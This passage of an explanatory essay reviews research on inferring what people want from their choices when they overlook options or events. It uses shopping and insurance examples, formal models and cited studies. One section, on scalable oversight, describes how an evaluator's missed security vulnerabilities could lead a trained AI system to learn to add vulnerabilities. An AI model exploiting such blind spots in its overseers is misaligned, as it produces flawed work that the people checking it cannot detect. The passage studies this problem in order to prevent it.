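The observer has to assume some $P(S \mid r)$, and what it infers depends on that assumption. A thrifty shopper probably looks harder for cheap packs. If thrifty shoppers notice B 80% of the time and shoppers who like flashy packs notice it only 20% of the time, the robot becomes 77% confident that a shopper who buys A likes flashy packs, up from 63%.

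An observer's inference also depends on whether people miss options independently or together. Suppose that the shop stocks five plain packs as good as B. Economists often use a specification of Manski's in which each option enters the consideration set independently. Under that specification, if the shopper has an even chance of noticing each plain pack and buys A, the robot becomes 89% confident that she likes flashy packs, because a thrifty shopper would have had to miss all five. If all five are instead on a bottom shelf that she had an even chance of looking at, the figure is 61%. People often miss related options for a single reason, so an observer who treats each oversight as independent will tend to be overconfident.

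After three purchases of A, an observer who assumes that the shopper always sees both packs is 99.8% confident that she prefers A. If the observer instead assumes that she has an independent 50% chance of noticing B each week, the figure is 83%. If the observer assumes that she either knew about B from the start or never notices it, the figure is 63%, the same as after one purchase. In this last case it drifts back towards 50% as the run gets longer, because a shopper who knew both packs and preferred A would still, on the Boltzmann rule, buy B now and then. A long unbroken run therefore suggests that she has never seen B, in which case her purchases are no evidence of her taste.

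### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman and colleagues studied a robot that commits to one wrong set of options instead of averaging over possible sets, a mistake they call choice set misspecification. They compare $C_R$, the options the robot thinks the person had, with $C_H$, the options she actually had. They also ask whether her best option, the one she would rate highest across both sets, is in $C_R$, $C_H$ or both.

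Each class has a letter and a number. The letter is A if her set contains the best option and B if only the robot's set does. The number is 1 if the robot's set is part of hers, 2 if hers is part of the robot's, and 3 if each contains something the other lacks. There is no class B1, because a set inside hers can't contain an option that hers lacks. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases in which she picks an option outside the robot's set, because the robot can then detect that its assumption about her options was wrong and fall back on a safe default.

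If a thrifty peanut shopper overlooks the pack she would have preferred, her oversight is a case of B2. If she likes flashy packs, the same oversight is a case of A2, because she would have bought A anyway. The robot therefore can't classify the oversight without knowing her taste, which is what it was trying to infer.

To measure these errors, Freedman and colleagues built four gridworlds, which are simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares. Each route starts in the top left corner and ends at a goal in the bottom right, or after 35 steps. Some squares contain lava, in amounts between 0 and 1. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of the lava crossed, the steps taken and whether it reaches the goal. The robot knows the weight on the goal and must infer the other two weights from one demonstrated route.

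For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets on each map, which makes 24 trials. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in $C_H$, and the robot interpreted it once with the correct set and once with $C_R$. They compared the two resulting posteriors using entropy and regret. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. They subtracted the entropy of the mistaken posterior from that of the correct one, so a positive entropy change means that the mistake made the robot overconfident. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by planning with the mistaken posterior instead of the correct one. It can be negative, because a mistake can happen to move the robot closer to the truth.

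| Class | Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | All of the person's, and more | Both | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Some of the person's, and others | Both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | All of the person's, and more | Only the robot | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Some of the person's, and others | Only the robot | 2.06 | 6.38 |

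The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often did no harm. The high mean in B3 comes from a few trials with very large regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half of the total for all 24 trials, and without it the mean would be about 1.1. The worst trial in B2 had a regret of 1.6. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake can do serious harm in B3, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse B3 is on average.

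A1 and A3 tended to make the robot overconfident, A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident, and B3 had no clear tendency. The thrifty peanut shopper is an exception. It is a case of B2, but it makes the robot overconfident, 88% sure when it should be 50% sure.

### How the robot can learn the opposite of the truth

An observer using reward inference infers that people like whatever distinguishes their choice from the alternatives. If the alternatives the observer assumes they considered are all better than what they chose, the observer wrongly infers that they like what makes their choice worse.

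Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has only two routes in mind, both long and through lava. She takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set contains both routes and some shorter ones (B2), it correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long journeys. If the set omits the route she turned down, and every other route in it is shorter and has less lava than the one she took (B3), her choice is the worst on both counts. The robot then infers that she wants to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

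They argue that B2 is protected from this. The robot's set then includes everything the person considered, so it must include something worse than her choice, as long as she considered more than one option. But the peanut shopper considered only one option. Pack A is the worst pack in the robot's set for a thrifty shopper, so the robot concludes that she is probably not thrifty.

Noticing one worse option may not help much either, because it rules out the very worst inference but can leave one that is nearly as bad. Suppose that she also noticed a pack D, which is as plain as B and a worse bargain than A. It is worth 0 to a shopper who likes flashy packs and −1 to a thrifty one. If the robot knows that she saw only A and D, her purchase of A correctly leaves its confidence that she likes flashy packs at 50%. If it assumes that she also saw B, its confidence rises to 87%, almost the 88% it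 reached without D.

### When the errors cancel out

The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the choice $c$ using the set $C$. Regret is then

$$\text{Regret}(C_H, C_R) = R(C_H, c) - R(C_R, c)$$

Swapping the two sets gives the person the options the robot assumed, and makes the robot assume the options she had. If she still makes the same choice $c$, the regret becomes $R(C_R, c) - R(C_H, c)$, which is the original regret with the opposite sign. The average regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version.

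The theorem assumes that the person chooses the same thing from either set. This holds in A1 and A2, where both sets contain her best option. It fails for the thrifty shopper, who picks A if she sees only A but would probably pick B if she saw both. In general, it fails whenever someone overlooked an option they would have chosen, and these are the oversights that leave people worse off.

The other assumption, that swapped pairs are equally likely, also fits unawareness poorly. A robot with the shop's full catalogue will usually overestimate how many options a shopper is aware of, so its errors won't cancel out.

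### Is it safer to assume a large choice set?

Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise erring on the side of a large $C_R$. They reason that this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely.

The second half of this is sound. A larger set is more likely to include poor options that the person rejected, and these keep the robot from inferring the opposite of her preferences. The first half is doubtful when she is unaware of some options. Adding options to the robot's set doesn't add them to hers, and each one may be better than anything she thought of, which would turn a case of A2 into a case of B2. A robot that assumes she saw everything is 88% confident that she likes flashy packs when there is one plain pack on the shelf, and 96% confident when there are five. If she is thrifty, the larger set has made the mistake worse. The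 evidence that A2 helps is also thin, since a mean regret of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials is indistinguishable from zero.

Another of their own tests, in a fifth gridworld, supports the same conclusion. The simulated person considered only routes that finish at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "the place where you stop". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and considered every route that would be best under some reward function. One of these routes avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person never thought of it and demonstrated a long route through some lava, which the robot took as a rejection of the lava-free route. The robot's regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2, and it was underconfident, with an entropy change of −0.614. It had followed the advice, since it considered every route the person did,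 plus others.

It would be better to list many options but assign each set of them a probability that the person considered it, as in the formula above. In the original example, this lowers the robot's confidence from 88% to 63%. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could also check its assumed choice set with the person, although asking about an option would reveal it.

Their study is early work, presented at a workshop in 2020. It used only simulated people, and the main experiment drew their choice sets at random, which the authors acknowledge is unrealistic.

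### Later tests

Several later studies examine what happens when an observer has the wrong model of a person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various systematic failings. One short-sighted person sees only the rewards within a few steps, so she heads for a small reward nearby and misses a larger one further off. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Across their tests, wrongly assuming that people follow the Boltzmann rule harmed the robot's inferences far more than the type of failing did when the robot knew about it.

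Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a contrived case. Under milder conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as they moved the robot's model closer to how these people played.

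But their guarantee doesn't cover the peanut shopper. It requires the probability of each choice to depend strongly enough on the person's reward function (the technical condition is strong log-concavity). While she is unaware of B, she buys A with probability 1 whether she likes flashy packs or a bargain, so her choice doesn't depend on her reward function.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, come closest to testing an overlooked option with real observers. A simulated walker in a maze can go to a pink goal or a yellow one. Blocks stand in the way, some with easily missed passages through them. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers pink but hasn't noticed the passages. She reaches pink in the one maze where she doesn't need them and settles for yellow in the other two. An algorithm that inferred only her reward assigned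 high confidence to her preferring yellow. An algorithm that jointly inferred her reward and whether she had noticed the passages identified her preference for pink, because of her choice in the maze where missing the passages made no difference.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In this scenario, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier scenarios. So people can allow for someone else's oversight, though many fail to. However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the passages, a hint that an observer in a supermarket doesn't get.

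*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same kind of sum over what a person may have attended to, but it takes the reward as known and infers what drivers tend to ignore. With 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered their tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones well. It did less well with parked cars, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that the drivers attended to them despite the bias. The study also shows that a wrong assumption about attention can lead to a poor fit with behaviour. A simulated driver who often ignored ice crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best-fitting explanation in terms of reward predicted that the driver would cross the first and mostly avoid the second. An observer could take a poor fit like this as a sign that something is missing from the model. The peanut shopper's purchases give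 no such sign, because a taste for flashy packs explains them very well.

Similar errors can arise when people compare answers from language models and overlook a difference between them. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In every pair, most evaluators pick the better answer. But A's merits are hard to see and C's faults are obvious next to B, so the majority for B over C is five times as large as the other two in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better answer). No single set of scores fits all three results, because A's lead over C would have to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. If evaluators see each pair equally often and the majorities are small, the best-fitting scores put B above A, even though most people who compared the two chose A.

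Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds could not be fit by any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The difference is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that pooling different voters and questions could also explain it.

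*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models, as observers, interpret people's choices. The models were given descriptions of 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both closely matched a model of a rational chooser who weighs every option. The language models date from 2024, and the chooser could see every option, so the test included no overlooked options for them to detect. But interpreting the peanut shopper's choice in the same way, as a comparison of everything available, would lead to the 88% answer.

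## Is it enough to model the person as having mistaken beliefs?

An observer can avoid misreading the peanut shopper without a special theory of unawareness. It can suppose that she believed something false, such as that the plain pack had sold out, in which case her purchase of pack A reveals little about her taste. This conclusion is right even though she never thought about the plain pack.

Existing methods of reward inference model ignorance as a false or uncertain belief over a state space that the person and the observer share. This is often good enough for estimating what the person wants, but it can go badly wrong when the observer uses the supposed belief for anything else.

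### Ignorance as a low probability

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model of this kind. A person walks to lunch across a simulated map that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. He has a reward for eating at each place and a probability distribution $p(s)$ over states of the world, such as which places are open. He may also be prone to temptation, which the model represents as extra weight on rewards that are close at hand. He follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to the rewards he expects given his beliefs. The observer starts with a prior over his rewards, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and infers all three jointly from his route.

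In one case the walker goes the long way round, past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, and ends up at the café. His route suggests that he likes noodles if he was confident the shop was open; otherwise, the route is equally likely whether he likes noodles or not. The observer therefore doesn't conclude that he dislikes noodles just because he didn't eat any.

To compare the model with people's explanations, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the noodle walk and another 31 to explain a walk that ended at a donut shop although another branch was closer. The three best explanations of each walk were the same for the model and the participants, and both ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation. In a further experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose donuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to his preferring the café, and 54% of the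 participants thought he did. But this experiment was about temptation, and with a margin of error of seven points, the participants may have been evenly split.

One participant wrote about the donut walk, "He did not know there was a closer location". Evans and colleagues translate explanations like this into a probability below 15% that the closer branch is open. But a walker with that belief is more than 85% sure that the branch is closed, whereas a walker who has never heard of it has no opinion. If a friend suggested meeting there, the first would object that it was closed and the second would ask where it was. The model cannot represent the second walker, because $p(s)$ gives him a probability for every state on the observer's list. This limitation doesn't matter if the observer only wants to explain why he walked past.

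### An estimate of what comes next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, need to know much less about what a person believes. They consider someone who watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A common method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip is heading. A chess player may prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, even if all she wants is to win. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip as

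$$r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

The clip lasts $T$ steps, and each $r$ is the reward for one step, given the state $s$ and the robot's action $a$. The last term, $V(s_T)$, is the person's estimate, which may be wrong, of the reward still to come after the final state. The observer fits $r$ and $V$ together using the Boltzmann rule for two options, then keeps only $r$. It can separate them because $V$ cancels when two clips end in the same state, so a preference between those clips depends on $r$ alone.

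They prove that this works under two main conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. The effects of the starting point must also fade over time in the imagined future. If $r$ and $V$ then fit all her preferences between clips, $r$ ranks complete futures as she does, however wrong her picture of the world is.

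The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought that a robot walking into a wall would come out on the opposite side, so she put a high value on every corner. Although the two made different choices, the method recovered the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for a map of 25 squares. The simulated people also followed the assumed choice rule exactly.

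This approach can tolerate some kinds of unawareness. $V$ assigns a single number to each state, and the observer doesn't need to know how the person arrived at it. Somebody who has never thought of earthquakes will be a little too optimistic about living in an uninsured house, and so will somebody who has ruled them out. Both errors end up in $V$, which the observer discards.

However, to find out how much a person would mind an earthquake, the observer has to show her a clip containing one, and this tells her about earthquakes. Her $V$ then changes, so no single $V$ fits her choices both before and after. Using only pairs of clips with the same ending would avoid this problem, as long as her reward function stayed the same.

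Another difficulty is that a clip may contain something the person has no concept of. Someone who has never heard of asbestos will seem not to mind it, like the flat-hunter who had never thought about soundproofing. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person's reward depends on a state she observes, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### Features that an evaluator misses

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, deal with mistakes about what is in front of the person. Their setting is an evaluator who rates the work of an AI system that she doesn't fully understand. They describe each piece of work by a list of features, and assume that its true value to her is a weighted sum of them:

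$$G = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad G_O = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

Here $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present, $\epsilon_\omega$ is how strongly she believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much she likes it. The observer sees only her rating, $G_O$, and wants to know the true value, $G$. Lang and Forré first assume that the observer knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, so only the weights $R$ are unknown.

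In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that she doesn't notice, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1) but she believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If she notices no vulnerability in any other block either, her ratings fit every possible weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so a system trained on the inferred weights might learn to add vulnerabilities.

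One more block can fix this, if it has the same true features and she notices the vulnerability. Suppose she rates the first block 2 and the new one −3. The only difference she sees between them is the vulnerability, so its weight must be −5. The observer can then correct the first block's rating from 2 to −3, even though she still thinks that block is fine.

Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values whenever the features of every possible piece of work are a weighted combination of the features she believed she saw. For this condition to hold, she must at least sometimes believe that a bad feature is present if it can ever occur. Their paper is purely theoretical.

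The evaluator in the example knows what a vulnerability is but missed one. An evaluator who had never heard of vulnerabilities would have a zero for that feature in every block, and more blocks would not help until somebody explained the idea to her. The zero is also ambiguous, as probability zero is, because an evaluator who checked the code and found it secure would have a zero there too.

The observer could instead leave vulnerabilities off the evaluator's list of features. Lang and Forré allow the observer to use a richer list than the evaluator's, provided that a linear map can translate both the features and the beliefs about them into hers. The map resembles the projections in Heifetz and colleagues' model of unawareness, which remove whatever can't be expressed in a poorer vocabulary. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the richer list.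 They suggest imitating the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a human evaluator, or by using an earlier version of it that might share her blind spots. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

This framework comes closest to representing a person who lacks a concept. But it defines her values as a weighted sum over her own features, so anything missing from those features has no value to her by definition. The observer must either give vulnerabilities a weight that can't be inferred from her ratings or give them no weight. Neither choice represents an evaluator who would care a great deal about vulnerabilities if somebody explained them to her.

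### The homeowner who declines earthquake cover

An insurance example allows a direct comparison between false belief and unawareness. This comparison rests on reasoning from the formal models, and no experiment has tested it.

A homeowner chooses between two insurance policies. One costs $1,000 a year more than the other. Its only advantage, stated deep in the small print, is that the insurer will rebuild the house after an earthquake. She picks the cheaper policy. The observer puts the chance of a destructive earthquake at 1% a year and considers two hypotheses about her. Either losing the house would be as bad for her as losing $200,000, or she wouldn't mind at all, perhaps because she plans to pull it down. The observer is initially 80% confident that she would mind. It uses the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 2$, as in the peanut example, and measures rewards in thousands of dollars.

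If she knows about the 1% risk and would mind the loss, the earthquake cover is worth $0.01 \times 200{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$ dollars to her. If she knows about the risk but wouldn't mind the loss, it is worth −$1,000. If she thinks an earthquake is impossible, it is worth −$1,000 whether or not she would mind the loss. The same is true if she has never thought of earthquakes, because the two policies then look the same to her except for price.

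| What the observer assumes about her | Chance that she picks the cheaper policy if she would mind the loss | Chance if she wouldn't | Observer's confidence that she would mind, after her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is aware of earthquakes and puts the risk at 1% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 35% |
| She gives earthquakes probability zero | 0.88 | 0.88 | 80% |
| She is unaware of earthquakes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 80% |

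An observer that assumes full awareness therefore concludes that she probably doesn't mind losing her house, and becomes 93% sure of this if she renews the cheaper policy a year later. The other two observers learn nothing from her choice about how much she would mind.

Now suppose a neighbour offers her a fee to promise him $200,000 if an earthquake destroys his house. If she gives earthquakes probability zero, she expects to profit from any fee, so the observer must predict that she will accept $1 and make the same promise to everybody else on the street. Replacing zero with a tiny probability barely helps. At one in 100,000, she would still accept any fee over $2.

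An observer who assumes that she is unaware makes no such prediction. Her earlier choices reflect no belief about earthquakes, so the observer cannot use them to calculate a fee. The neighbour's offer also brings earthquakes to her attention, which is the problem Li raised for any test that uses bets. Her answer will depend on what she believes once she has thought about earthquakes, and she may well refuse.

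The contrast depends on the neighbour stating the promise plainly. If he hid it in the small print of a contract that paid the homeowner $1, one who had never thought of earthquakes would also sign, because she would notice only the payment.

### When the two models disagree

The zero-probability model and the unawareness model lead to the same estimate of her reward function if they give her observed choices the same probability under every candidate reward function. Her choice between the two insurance policies meets this condition because the extra cover only matters if there is an earthquake, and in both models that possibility has no effect on her choice.

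The condition can fail when a payoff depends on the event not happening. Suppose that the dearer policy has a different extra clause, which refunds $2,000 after any year without an earthquake. No insurer would offer this, but it makes the sums easy. She again picks the cheaper policy. The observer now wants to know whether she cares about money, starts at 50%, and assumes that she would pick at random if she didn't. If she is certain that there will be no earthquake, she has turned down a sure gain of $1,000, and the probability that she doesn't care about money rises to 81%. If she is unaware of earthquakes and the clause means nothing to her, she has simply avoided paying $1,000 more, and the probability falls to 36%. The two models thus push the observer in opposite directions. (The refund exploits the same symmetry as the three contracts in Schipper's test.)

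Schipper's "impersonal" theory avoids this disagreement with its blank state. An observer who uses an ordinary state space and assigns probability zero to "earthquake" has no such state.

Even when the two models agree about her reward function, they can lead the assistant to make different decisions for her. Whether they do depends on whose beliefs the assistant uses.

Suppose the assistant uses its own estimate of the risk and only needs to know what she wants. With 80% confidence that she would mind the loss, it values the cover at $0.8 \times 0.01 \times 200{,}000 = 1{,}600$ dollars. The cover costs $1,000, so the assistant recommends the more expensive policy under both the false-belief model and the unawareness model. An assistant that assumed full awareness would value the cover at about $700 and leave her uninsured. For this purpose, the important step is to stop assuming that she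 had thought of everything, and a false-belief model does that as well as a model of unawareness.

This agreement also requires her reward function to stay the same as her awareness grows. In Schipper's theory, a person's utilities can differ between awareness levels, and Schipper doubts that they stay the same except in rather special cases. If they change, an assistant that applies her old reward function to earthquakes may be wrong about what she wants, whichever model it used to estimate that function.

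Suppose the assistant gives some weight to her beliefs, which is often sensible, since she may know more than it does about her house and the area. If it treats the zero as her opinion and averages it with its own 1%, it gets 0.5%. The cover is then worth only $800, so the assistant advises against it. It has treated her not having thought of the possibility as evidence that her house is safe. If it relied entirely on the zero, it would also sell promises to the neighbours on her behalf for $1 each, even though it estimates that each promise has an expected cost of $2,000. An assistant that models her as unaware recognises that she has no opinion to average with its own, so it stays at 1% and recommends the cover.

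Modelling her as unaware doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. If the assistant judged every contract as she does, it would overlook earthquakes too and sell the same promises. It has to evaluate the contracts in its own richer state space and recognise that she has no belief about earthquakes.

### Mention and evidence

The two models also differ in what would change her mind. If she has never thought of earthquakes, asking "Have you considered earthquakes?" may be enough. If she has considered and dismissed them, she can answer yes and carry on as before, so she needs a reason to reconsider.

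Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event by how likely the evidence is if the event happens, divided by how likely it is otherwise. If she gives an earthquake probability zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. The cover pays for itself once her probability reaches 0.5%. If she starts at one chance in 100,000, getting there takes evidence about 500 times as likely in a year with an earthquake as in a year without one, which a bare mention of earthquakes does not provide.

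De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model an assistant whose advice consists of asking whether the person has considered a particular action. The person first chooses an action $a$ by a version of the Boltzmann rule in which some actions come to mind more readily than others. The assistant then suggests an action $a'$, and she switches to it with probability

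$$\frac{\exp(\beta_2 [Q(a') - Q(a)])}{1 + \exp(\beta_2 [Q(a') - Q(a)])}$$

where $Q$ is her own estimate of how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and $\beta_2$ is how reliably she chooses the better of the two. The suggestion doesn't change $Q$, so it can work without giving her any new information. Suppose $\beta_2 = 2$. If the suggested action had no chance of coming to mind but is worth 1 more to her than her own choice, she goes from never choosing it to switching with probability 0.88. If she had considered the action and thinks it worth 1 less, the probability is only 0.12.

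De Peuter and Kaski tested this assistant in simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory. The simulated people did better with its advice than with assistants that first learned their reward function and then made the decisions for them. They also did better when the assistant inferred their biases than when it ignored those biases. But De Peuter and Kaski programmed the simulated people to respond to suggestions according to versions of their model, so the results are not evidence of how real people respond when an assistant mentions a possibility.

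Their formula suits the peanut shopper, who overlooked an option she could already judge, but it doesn't quite suit the homeowner, who overlooked an event. When somebody mentions earthquakes, the value of the cover itself changes, because she can now see what it is for. If she would mind losing the house and settles on a risk of about 1%, the cover's value rises from −$1,000 to $1,000. The formal models don't imply that she will settle on that figure, and she might overestimate the risk or dismiss it at once.

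In practice, mentioning a possibility may also provide evidence for it. If a geologist asks the homeowner whether she has thought about earthquakes, she may reasonably suspect that the geologist has a reason for asking, even if she dismissed the risk years ago. Schipper gives the example of somebody who loves onions and becomes aware that an eminent expert suspects them of causing a fatal disease. The news both introduces a new possibility and gives a reason to take it seriously.

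Her reaction to a mention of earthquakes is therefore only a clue to whether she had already thought of them. If she buys the cover as soon as a stranger with no expertise says the word "earthquake", she probably hadn't. If she doesn't buy it, she may have dismissed the risk long ago, or she may have just thought of it for the first time and decided it was too small to worry about.

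## Could unawareness explain any choice, whatever the person wants?

So far, the observer has had a short list of things that the shopper or the homeowner might have missed. If it instead allows that a person might have missed anything, then whatever she does is compatible with whatever she might want, and the observer can't learn what she wants by watching her. This is a special case of a general result about people who make mistakes.

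### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. Her reward function $R$ represents what she wants. Her planner $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her errors, biases and blind spots. Her behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what she does in every situation $s$. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

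$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer wants to infer $R$ from $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows $\pi$ completely, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing new by watching her for longer.

Even so, it cannot rule out any reward function. They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Results like this are known as "no free lunch" theorems, after a proof that no optimisation method beats the others on every problem.

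An assistant in this position can't avoid the risk of large regret by being cautious. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if an assistant must buy the shopper one of two packs and can't rule out either taste, it can do no better than toss a coin. In the worst case, its expected regret is then half the regret of buying her the wrong pack.

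### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is Occam's razor, which is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the shopper |
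|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and buys A by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates doing what she does, and always does what she hates most |

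We can generate $\pi$ from any compatible explanation by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines of code then turn $\pi$ into any of the explanations in the table. So in any reasonable programming language, each explanation in the table is at most a few lines longer than the simplest compatible explanation.

Every explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, a shopper who seeks out bargains could be someone who hates bargains and is perfectly bad at avoiding them. The two explanations are about equally simple, so we can't use Occam's razor to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that taking a program's running time into account doesn't help either.

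The weakest step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their conclusion that a preference for simplicity misleads the observer also depends on this conjecture. They support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic planner would contain. For example, the planner would have to specify exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why the number shifts what they will pay for wine by less. But any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must reproduce these quirks too. If the behaviour comes from something like beliefs and desires, describing them might be the shortest way to generate it.

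In that case, favouring simpler explanations would count against the ones in the table. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program, so an absurd explanation ten bits longer than the true one would be about 1,000 times less likely. The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because a program that looks for the largest number is the same length as one that looks for the smallest.

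### A person who thinks only of what she does

Unawareness offers an even easier way to fit any reward function to any behaviour. Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that a person is aware of in situation $s$. Suppose that she always takes the best action she is aware of, as measured by $Q_R(s,a)$, the total reward she expects in the long run from action $a$. Now take any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$:

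$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Let } A(s) = \{\pi(s)\} \text{ in every situation } s.\\
&\text{Then } \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q_R(s,a) = \pi(s) \text{ in every situation } s.
\end{aligned}$$

If a person is aware of only one action, it is the best one she is aware of, whatever she wants. The Boltzmann rule also gives that action a probability of 1, whatever her preferences.

The shopper who buys pack A may therefore like flashy packs or want a bargain. She may even hate peanuts, if it hasn't occurred to her that she could go without. If she buys A one week and B the next, we can suppose that each week she was aware only of the pack she bought. If she buys them unpredictably, we can suppose that the pack that comes to mind varies at random, with the same probabilities as her purchases.

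Mathematically, this planner is the same as the indifferent planner in the table, since both produce $\pi$ for every reward function. But it is a more believable description of a person, because it is more reasonable to think that the shopper picks the best thing she can think of than that she buys peanuts by pure reflex. Assuming that people are rational doesn't rule out this explanation, because she makes no mistake about anything she has in mind.

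She doesn't need to be quite so oblivious, either. Her choice fits a reward function as long as she was unaware of the options she would have liked better. She could rank six packs on a shelf in 720 ways. If she saw them all and bought pack A because it was her favourite, A must come first, which leaves 120 rankings. If she may have seen only A, all 720 remain. If we assume that she compared A with at least one other pack, we exclude only the rankings in which A comes last, which leaves 600.

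Economists ran into the same difficulty with revealed preference, the principle that a person prefers the option she chooses to the others available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, note that an observer can always claim she ignored the other options, in which case her choice reveals no preference. They credit Daniel Hausman with observing that any preference can then explain any choice. To recover some preferences, they assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices.

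Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption often isn't enough to recover a person's preferences. As Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, somebody whose choices are perfectly consistent may be attending only to what she chooses. Under this assumption, we can therefore infer preferences only from people who make certain inconsistent choices, whereas standard theory infers them from people who choose consistently. When Freer and Nosratabadi applied the assumption to data from an earlier experiment, they could not recover any preferences for 63% of the participants. On average they recovered one of 45 possible comparisons per person, or nine if they assumed that everybody had compared at least two options. The assumption is also hard to test on small menus because it can explain any pattern of choices among three items, as *Limited attention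 and models of choice* (2025) notes.

When people compare two answers from a language model, they see both, but they can still overlook a difference between them. In Xing's model, the log odds $\ell_{ij}$ that an evaluator picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

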